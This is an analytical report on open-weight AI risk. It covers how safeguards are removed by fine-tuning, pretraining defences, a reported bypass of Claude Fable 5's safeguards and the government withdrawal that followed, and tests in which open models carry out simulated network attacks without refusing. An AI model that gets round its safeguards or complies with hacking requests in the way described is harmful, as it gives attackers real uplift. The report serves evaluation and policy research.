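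OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss. Outside experts had reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked most urgent.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since its release. This does not undermine OpenAI's test, because OpenAI designed it on the assumption that people would remove the safeguards. It would be a serious problem for a release that relied on the model's refusals for safety.

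### The baseline moved during the test

When the work began, OpenAI's main open-weight comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Alibaba then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and OpenAI tested both and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. Within weeks, these new models had reduced the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss.

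The comparison was also rough. OpenAI did not give its rivals' models the same dangerous training, so it probably underestimated them and overstated what gpt-oss would add. Other flaws would have the opposite effect. A real attacker might have better data or software than the researchers used, and test scores leave out convenience. Gpt-oss-120b runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Kimi K2 is far larger and needs many, so gpt-oss-120b is more useful to an amateur with one rented processor even if the two models score equally.

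Wallace and colleagues also saw that a series of releases, each adding little, could together reach a dangerous level, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. They did this in their own test by checking both whether gpt-oss beat its rivals and whether it reached High, a fixed limit that does not rise when a rival publishes a stronger model.

A fixed capability limit works only if every developer observes it. Open-weight models have moved well past gpt-oss since its release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks in the test. Both closed models are much newer than ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that OpenAI treated as High in biology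 in July 2025, so GLM-5.2 has probably passed the High level that gpt-oss stayed below.

The case against withholding a model is strongest when an equally capable one is already available to download. If a company now declines to publish a model as capable as GLM-5.2, an attacker can download GLM-5.2 instead, while people who would have used the withheld model well lose out. Gpt-oss-120b, for example, nearly matched o3 on a test of medical conversations, which could make it useful to clinics that keep their records in-house.

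A single developer is right to say that holding back a model achieves nothing if a true equivalent is already public. But this argument doesn't apply to whoever publishes first, and an equivalent model has to match on cost and ease of use as well as scores. The argument also works badly as a policy for a whole industry. In the summer of 2025, three companies published models of similar strength in biology within weeks of one another, and the later ones could each point to the others. Had the models been dangerous, each company could have said that its own restraint would achieve nothing, even though restraint by all three would have achieved a lot. A rule could solve this problem if it bound every developer, but it may not if it bound only those in one country.

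*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, tries to combine comparison with other models and a fixed limit. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) would require the most intensive tests and an outside audit for a model stronger than the best closed ones, but only a simplified evaluation for one far behind them. Developers would suspend any release that crossed a fixed red line, and would periodically review whether many small steps had changed what was safe to publish. The framework sensibly sets a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, since the developer cannot add protection after release, but it does not quantify the difference.

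### Do models help novices make biological weapons?

All of these results are test scores, and most of the biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring what a model adds to people's own abilities, with a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

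People in the comparison group may use web search and other ordinary tools. A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means it makes people five times as successful. If people succeed only with the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as the most serious warning. When they reviewed the existing studies in January 2026, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, they found too few participants, missing comparison groups and methods too different to compare.

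*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a better study, appeared the next month. It describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus. About half could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

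Those percentages represent four and five people, so the difference means little. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and a combined estimate put the gain at about 1.4 times, with a range that included no gain. The trial is much better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. If AI had made novices five times as successful, around 25 people in the AI group should have finished. The models came from the same generation as gpt-oss, so the result supports OpenAI's decision better than any test score does.

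In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reach a more worrying conclusion. They use examples of models' answers to argue that models can already guide motivated users towards developing biological weapons. Their conclusion is compatible with the trial's finding, because the trial measured beginners, who may be unable to carry out even correct guidance at the bench. The trial provides little evidence about people with some scientific training, who would make fewer practical mistakes and might gain more from good advice.

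It also provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, because large trials take months and developers release new models faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how a rise in ordinary test scores changes the help people get, then running new trials only when the estimate looks alarming. That would require many more trials than exist. For now, the best evidence shows no large benefit to novices from the models of 2025, and the evidence about today's open-weight models consists mainly of test scores, which have risen a great deal.

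### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

OpenAI tried a mild version of data filtering with gpt-oss. It removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without this reduction.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. A program first searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology, and more than 90% passed. A small AI classifier could then check the rest and keep the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

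The filtered models did no better than chance on fill-in-the-answer questions about the removed material, but matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading. They still resisted after the researchers attacked them with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Defences added after training failed far sooner. One such defence wore off even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, so a business could remove it by accident. The International AI Safety Report (2025) likewise found that attackers could reverse such defences with fewer than 100 examples. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Anthropic has also found that filtering reduces harmful abilities and preserves useful ones.

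The result is impressive, but the attack used only about 34 processor-hours (17 hours on two processors). At $2 an hour, an attacker with the million-dollar budget in OpenAI's test could buy 500,000 processor-hours, about 15,000 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not a lot and expect the shortage of good training material to be the greater obstacle. They note that the research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost would stop most amateurs but not the attacker OpenAI imagined, and nobody has yet shown that filtering can stop such an attacker.

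Filtering also fails if the attacker supplies the missing knowledge. When the researchers gave a filtered model a relevant scientific abstract, the model could use it to answer questions. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. Someone who can already find the right document gains less from the model, although help understanding it may still be valuable.

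A model that knows little about dangerous viruses is also unlikely to help legitimate users, such as a virologist developing a vaccine. The general tests showed no loss, but they did not measure this kind of help. The experiment also measured only factual knowledge, in small models that cannot hold a conversation. Multiple-choice tests of this kind are easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of the main test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers had to remove the questions that models could guess.

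### Training the knowledge into a removable part

A developer could train two models on different data, one for the virologist and a safer one to publish, but that would double the cost. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method called GRAM, which Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio have tested.

Before training, the researchers add a small group of extra neurons to each layer for every sensitive subject, such as virology. When the model trains on virology text, it makes predictions with both its general weights and the virology neurons, but training changes the general weights less often than the virology neurons. The specialist knowledge therefore collects in the extra neurons. Deleting them after training removes most of it, and the rest of the model keeps working.

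The researchers scored the altered model by how far through training an ordinary model had reached the same level, so a score of 0.5 means it performs as well as the ordinary model did halfway through. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a subject's neurons removed the ability almost as well as never training on that subject, and the general score stayed close to the ordinary model's. Fine-tuning on malicious data then recovered little of the ability, but it recovered almost all of it after a method meant to erase the knowledge from a finished model.

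A developer can keep or remove each of the four parts, so one training run can produce 16 versions of the model. Filtering would require 16 runs. GRAM also worked better with badly labelled data, which matters because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training text, filtering let the unlabelled dangerous documents through, while GRAM still directed much of their content into the right neurons.

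The developer of an open-weight model could publish a version without the sensitive parts and offer the complete model to vetted laboratories through a controlled service. A safety rule could then require the developer to withhold a particular ability rather than the whole model, which is a milder measure and so easier to justify as necessary.

The method is far from ready for that. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of gpt-oss-120b, and the researchers have not worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions. The measure of success is also relative. Larger models lost a greater share of the removed ability but were still better at it than smaller ones, so a very large model might remain dangerous with the part deleted. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any product and is not sure it ever will.

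### Few developers have followed OpenAI's example

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They proposed four approaches suited to the risks of open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Stephen Casper worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent, and some developers may run tests that they do not publish. Even so, outsiders have very little published information with which to judge most of these releases.

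Cost is part of the explanation. At $2 per processor-hour, the computing for gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4.2 million. A tester who spent the $1 million assumed for the attacker would add nearly a quarter to that cost, and would also need OpenAI's experience in training models. Requiring this test of every open-weight developer would be disproportionate for most of them. Stepwise testing would suit them better, with adversarial training only for models that match or beat the best open-weight model in a dangerous field. Shared testing tools would reduce the burden further, but Casper and colleagues found that few exist.

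American developers are under little outside pressure to do more. MacCarthy (2026) wrote in August that the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently left out open-weight models, including Meta's. If so, Amazon's Ergo would be exempt too. The reviews would then cover closed models but omit the ones a developer cannot correct after release.

Z.ai has since taken more care with GLM-5.3 than SaferAI's results for GLM-5.2 might suggest. According to Tse and colleagues, the company first let vetted security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai helped write that account, which does not include the evaluation results. Even so, this order is a real improvement because it gives outsiders a chance to find a serious problem while the company can still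 withhold the weights, and it requires little beyond some delay.

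## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the move to Chinese models

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models from customers everywhere for 19 days. Days after the withdrawal began, in mid-June, Z.ai published GLM-5.2. Neither Anthropic nor its customers chose the withdrawal, so it is the closest thing yet to a natural experiment on whether customers move to less regulated developers when a rule takes a product away. Use of Chinese models rose sharply that month, but low prices explain the rise better than the order does.

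### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity* that the letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes running a script that queried Fable every minute until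 it stopped answering at 9:59 pm. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale.

The government feared that people could get round Fable's safeguards and use it for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found one way to do so. Anthropic tested the finding and concluded that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do everything the researchers had got Fable to do. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

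Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because the government has not published the letter. Tech Policy Press notes a single-source report that officials also worried a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. If that is true, the government had a stronger reason to act than the one Anthropic rebutted.

On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added a new filter, and Fable returned the next day. While Fable was withdrawn, Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 by pointing out that some frontier models "can suddenly become unavailable" (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% in a day.

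### The rise in Chinese models' use

The most striking figures come from OpenRouter, an online marketplace where customers can switch freely between more than 400 models. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, an article by Nikkei Asia, reports that Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens there in the last week of June. That was more than double the level at the end of May and 78% above the figure for American models, which must therefore have been about 14 trillion:

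$$\frac{25 \text{ trillion}}{1.78} \approx 14 \text{ trillion}$$

So Chinese models had about 64% of the combined total. Despite the article's headline, these figures appear to cover all of OpenRouter's users, not only American firms.

The article attributes part of the rise to the order, which made customers fear that other American models could become unavailable without warning. CEPA, a think tank, similarly argues that customers in Europe and Asia now want more predictable suppliers, and that no country can suddenly ban the use of an open model.

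The loss of Fable cannot by itself explain why use of Chinese models doubled. Fable did not exist in late May. Customers had it for three days, and after losing it they could still buy the American models they had used in May. If the withdrawal caused the increase, it would have to be mainly because customers feared another one.

### What else was driving customers to Chinese models

Chinese models had been gaining on OpenRouter for months. Dataconomy reported in February that they accounted for 61% of the tokens processed by the ten most popular models (5.3 trillion of 8.7 trillion). That is close to the 64% at the end of June, though the June figure isn't limited to the top ten. Nikkei found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones several times since February. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC figures, reported that the Chinese share among American companies had exceeded 30% in every week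 since 8 February, compared with an average of 11% over the previous year.

The Chinese models were also far cheaper. The table lists July prices reported by Fortune (2026) and by Cheng (2026) in *China's cheap AI flood*.

| Model | Country | Price per million output tokens | Fable 5's price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | $0.28 | 179 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | $0.87 | 57 |
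| GLM-5.2 | China | $4.40 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | China | $15 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | $25 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | US | $50 | 1 |

Prices were changing quickly. In mid-June Gordon gave a price of $3.48 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, four times the July figure. Differences in token use may make the gap in total cost smaller than the gap in the table, but they would have to be very large to eliminate it.

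American customers had also begun to notice how much they were spending on AI. Hwang, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, writes that several American AI companies had switched from flat subscriptions to charging per token. Amazon, Walmart and other large customers responded by capping AI use or steering staff towards cheaper models.

GLM-5.2 came out in the same week as the order, so their effects are hard to separate. The investor Tunguz had already observed that use of open models on OpenRouter jumps with each launch, as developers try the new model, and then settles at a higher level. GLM-5.2 ranked fifth among roughly 500 models in one large set of tests, which made it strong enough to attract that kind of attention. But DeepSeek had the largest share of any Chinese company in June, at 19%. Its share had been about 9% in January, according to Michigan Public's *American AI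 is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), so at least part of its growth probably came before the order.

OpenRouter is also a poor guide to business as a whole. Its users are mainly engineers, who can change models easily, and Cheng notes that they include many independent developers and start-ups that watch their costs. Billing data from Ramp, a corporate card provider, show a much smaller shift. Fortune (2026) reported in August that 6.1% of Ramp's customers that spend money on AI were paying for platforms that offer open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January, while Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated.

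Token counts also exaggerate the change in spending, because a company can move most of its tokens to a cheaper Chinese model and still spend most of its money on an American one. Tunguz calculated that the six models with most of OpenRouter's volume in one week of August cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens, against $20 for Fable 5. At those prices, 25 trillion tokens would cost $12.5 million, the same as about 0.6 trillion tokens from Fable 5.

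### Where Fable's users went

The best evidence about the people who lost access to Fable comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026). Hua followed 297 programmers who had used Fable in its first three days, tracking the changes they proposed to public software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can label these changes with the name of the model that helped write them.

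While Fable was available, 82.3% of the group's Claude-labelled changes named it. During the suspension, 74.6% named Opus 4.8. Most of the work Hua could trace therefore moved to another model from the same American company. Anthropic had monitored Fable more closely, retaining its customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards. But Opus 4.8 is also closed, so the work stayed on a service Anthropic controlled.

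Changes labelled as made with Claude were 6.7% of all the programmers' changes during the suspension, the same share as before Fable's release. If many of the programmers had given up Claude for Chinese models, that share would probably have fallen below its earlier level. However, most of their changes carried no Claude label, and Hua could not see which other tools they used. Some may have tried GLM-5.2.

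Many did not go back to Fable when it returned. In the first half of July, only 26.9% of the labelled changes named it. Another third had labels that named no model, mostly because of one programmer's settings, and excluding those, Fable's share was about 41%. One simple explanation is price and usage limits. Until 7 July, many subscribers could use at most half their weekly allowance on Fable, and after that they had to pay extra for it. According to the Ramp data that Tunguz cites, Fable accounted for only 6% of the tokens customers bought from Anthropic a month after its launch, and 11% of the spending.

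Later in July, Anthropic put Fable back into its more expensive subscriptions. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) attributes that decision mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps to a lesser extent from Kimi K3. Anthropic's closest rival at the top of the market was still another American company.

Chinese models' share of OpenRouter usage did not fall after 1 July. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) put their share of American companies' tokens at about 60% that month, while the highest weekly figure in CNBC's earlier data was 46%. Lasting distrust of American suppliers could explain this, but so could further price cuts. Cheng reports that free offers from Tencent and the American company Nvidia raised OpenRouter's total volume by about 150% in one week of July.

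Comparing American customers with foreign ones would help separate the two explanations. The order was aimed only at foreign nationals, so if distrust were the main cause, foreign customers should have switched more than American ones. But the published figures either combine the two groups or cover only American companies.

### The reasons customers gave

Customers who explained their switch mostly cited cost. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote on 27 June, while Fable was still suspended, that a move to cheaper Chinese models and other steps had cut the company's AI spending nearly in half. Lindy, a start-up, moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive told CNBC that this saved millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. DoorDash, a delivery company, said it gave Kimi "lower-level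 work" in programming because the results were better and cheaper.

Those decisions make sense even without fear of the government. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) says that most corporate work, such as summarising documents or answering customers, does not need the most capable model. The companies with the most to gain from cheap models were therefore unlikely to depend on Fable, the most expensive model in the table.

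The order had more influence on long-term planning. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, argues that customers learned from the order to keep a fallback for anything essential, and reports that more American businesses had begun to discuss open models. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Gordon that companies and governments would explore models from Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere as well as Chinese ones. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity. Some of the customers Anthropic lost may therefore have gone to another closely watched developer, and a business that keeps a Chinese model as a backup may hardly use it.

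### Customers moved, but development did not

Customers can switch to Chinese models without American laboratories moving abroad. Anthropic stayed in the United States and released another model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the day the government lifted the controls. American companies also kept growing while their share of OpenRouter's tokens shrank. An article that Willison quotes put OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion, up 35% in the quarter to date, after the company launched GPT-5.6 in July.

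Customers who switch to a Chinese open-weight model may still pay an American company to host it, and the Chinese developer may earn nothing from their use. Airbnb, for example, told CNBC that it mainly used American models and ran its few Chinese ones only through providers based in the United States.

Customers' choices could still affect development later. Z.ai's higher share price makes it easier to raise money for its next model. Shinichi Takayanagi of Boston Consulting Group told Nikkei that cheap open models could force American companies to lower their prices, leaving them with too little to invest and tempting them to neglect safety. Anthropic has since cut its prices, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $40 per million output tokens, $10 less than the previous version. But lower prices need not mean less investment. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of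 DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that after R1 appeared in 2025, use of both open and closed models grew and demand for computing did not fall.

Coinbase's switch to GLM and Kimi does not make a cyberattack more likely unless someone uses those models to attack or the company's own software becomes less secure. The displacement rate therefore depends on whether would-be attackers who lost Fable found equally dangerous help elsewhere, not on how many customers switched.

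Whether the order reduced risk depends on who was right about the flaw. If Anthropic was right, attackers could already get the same help from Kimi K2.7, so the order removed almost no risk. If the government was right that the bypass could open up abilities close to those of Mythos, the order removed a real risk, and little of it reappeared in China, however much of their usage customers moved there, because GLM-5.2 was not an adequate substitute. Kahn found no indication that GLM-5.2 could carry out whole attacks on its own, as Mythos could.

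### Was the order proportionate?

The order was suitable only if Fable gave attackers something they could not get from other models. Restricting access by nationality was an odd way to stop attackers. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a French hospital lost access.

The order is harder to justify as necessary. In less than three weeks, Anthropic trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also stops more harmless programming requests. That filter did not exist on 12 June, so the government can fairly argue that it needed a temporary measure, but milder ones were available. When Fable's filters blocked a request, Anthropic could pass it to the weaker Opus 4.8, and it could perhaps have done this for all security work until the new filter was ready. The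 government could also have included the exemption for trusted organisations in its first letter instead of adding it two weeks later.

The immediate disruption seems to have been milder than the protests suggested, at least for programmers. Hua's group proposed an average of 5.0 changes a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable's release. The share of changes accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable was available, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Almost all the changes were accepted, usually by the programmers who had written them, so the acceptance rate could easily miss a loss of quality. These figures also leave out the effects on other users. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses whose automated work stopped halfway through a task, and the organisations that used Mythos to find security flaws lost access to it for at least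 two weeks.

The greatest harm may be to customers' trust. The government published no criteria for withdrawing a model, so customers cannot judge which might be next or how to prepare. The government was able to reverse its order after 19 days, whereas a release of Fable's weights would have been irreversible, but customers' confidence will be harder to restore. Stating clearly what would trigger a withdrawal, and giving some notice in all but the most urgent cases, would have reduced this harm without weakening the government's power to act.

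None of this is much evidence for or against requiring tests before release, since Fable had already been through such tests. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards before the launch. Customers lost nothing they depended on while they waited. If the testers had found the bypass then, Anthropic could have delayed the launch by two or three weeks to add its filter. An executive order had already set up a federal process for reviewing leading models before release, but only on 2 June, a week before Fable's launch on 9 June.

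## Cyberattacks with open-weight models and the time that restrictions buy

Fable went back on general sale in July 2026, but Anthropic still offers Mythos, the less guarded version, only to selected organisations. Such a restriction keeps a dangerous ability from most attackers until some developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Until then, defenders can use the restricted model to find and fix weak points. Afterwards, the restriction mainly inconveniences legitimate customers. The capability gap, the number of months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, therefore limits how long a restriction can help.

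Defenders can't spend all of that time finding flaws and writing fixes, because a fix protects nobody until people install it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding a flaw takes one month, writing the fix takes another, and getting it onto most machines takes two more. Defenders would finish two months early if the gap were six months, but if it were three, attackers would have a month in which many machines were still exposed. Published estimates of the gap range from about three months to ten, so it matters a great deal which is right.

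### AISI's tests of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in this ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models from earlier months.

One part of the study used 70 separate tasks, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest would normally need an expert with ten years of experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

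The other part was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the steps range from exploring the network, through stealing passwords and moving between machines, to copying out the company's data. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier of hacking.

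AISI concluded that the gap was four to seven months. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run the DeepSeek model about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would help a lot on tasks the model sometimes completes, but not on tasks where it always gets stuck at the same step.

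The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the models started with access to it. But AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. AISI also warned against projecting the result forward. In April two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview (the forerunner of Mythos 5), had made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen, and nobody knew how soon an open model would repeat them.

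### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not repeat them. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together shortly before Moonshot published the weights. The table gives the main results from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The American models' average ExploitBench score comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

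| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. The model then tries to build an attack, and the score counts how many stages it reaches, from crashing the software to running any code. Kimi K3 reached 32% of the stages across all 41 flaws, but never the last and most dangerous stage.

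Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack on The Last Ones in one run out of ten. The best closed models managed six or seven. Ten runs are too few to fix the true success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But an attacker who can try again doesn't need a reliable model. If the rate really is 10%, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{20} \approx 0.88$$

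or 88%. A company that watches its network would probably notice some of the 19 other attempts, so the calculation suits poorly defended targets best. AISI and CAISI drew a similar conclusion. They judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once someone had directed it to and given it a way in.

The comparison also overstates the danger from closed models, because the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal may well do better with a weaker model that complies than with a stronger one that blocks the request, so open models can increase the risk long before they reach the frontier.

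The Decoder offers an explanation for why Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than its general scores suggest. US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have seen few examples of that skill. If this is right, safeguards on closed models both stop direct misuse and lengthen the time available to prepare. The effect did not last long, however, because Chinese developers found they could train the skill themselves.

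Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August, is the clearest case. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all its gains came from further training. The company's description of *GLM-5.3* says that the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company had expected during that training and more than doubled on tests of exploitation. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). When the security firm Irregular had it attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported. But GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims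 GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) says it matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0% at exploiting them.

An open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed the rest of that gap in the autumn. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on the easiest network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. A difference of one run in ten is too small to show which model is better, so "comparable" is the right word. Neither model got through the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI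 models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had already done so.

Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten would pay about $140 per success, which is still very cheap.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so this ability took about five months to become downloadable. AISI therefore thinks the gap has broadly held since July. The risk can still grow while the gap holds, because the ability that anyone can download keeps rising. Martin reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to match today's most capable closed models in 2027.

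### Why the estimates differ

Other measurements disagree with AISI's, and with one another. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models, using an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many hacking tests. The gap was smaller on Epoch's index of general ability, where it grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the opposite pattern: that model was further behind in general ability than in hacking. Lyptus Research estimated the gap in offensive hacking at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks of various skills, some with public questions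 and some with private ones.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, private tests | 8–10 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, public tests | 4–6 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Hacking | 5.7 |
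| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. Developers can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on questions that are public. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA, a public set of hard science questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 60.7%. The two tests measure different skills, so the scores don't prove that GLM-5.2 was trained on GPQA questions, but someone who looked only at GPQA would think the gap had closed.

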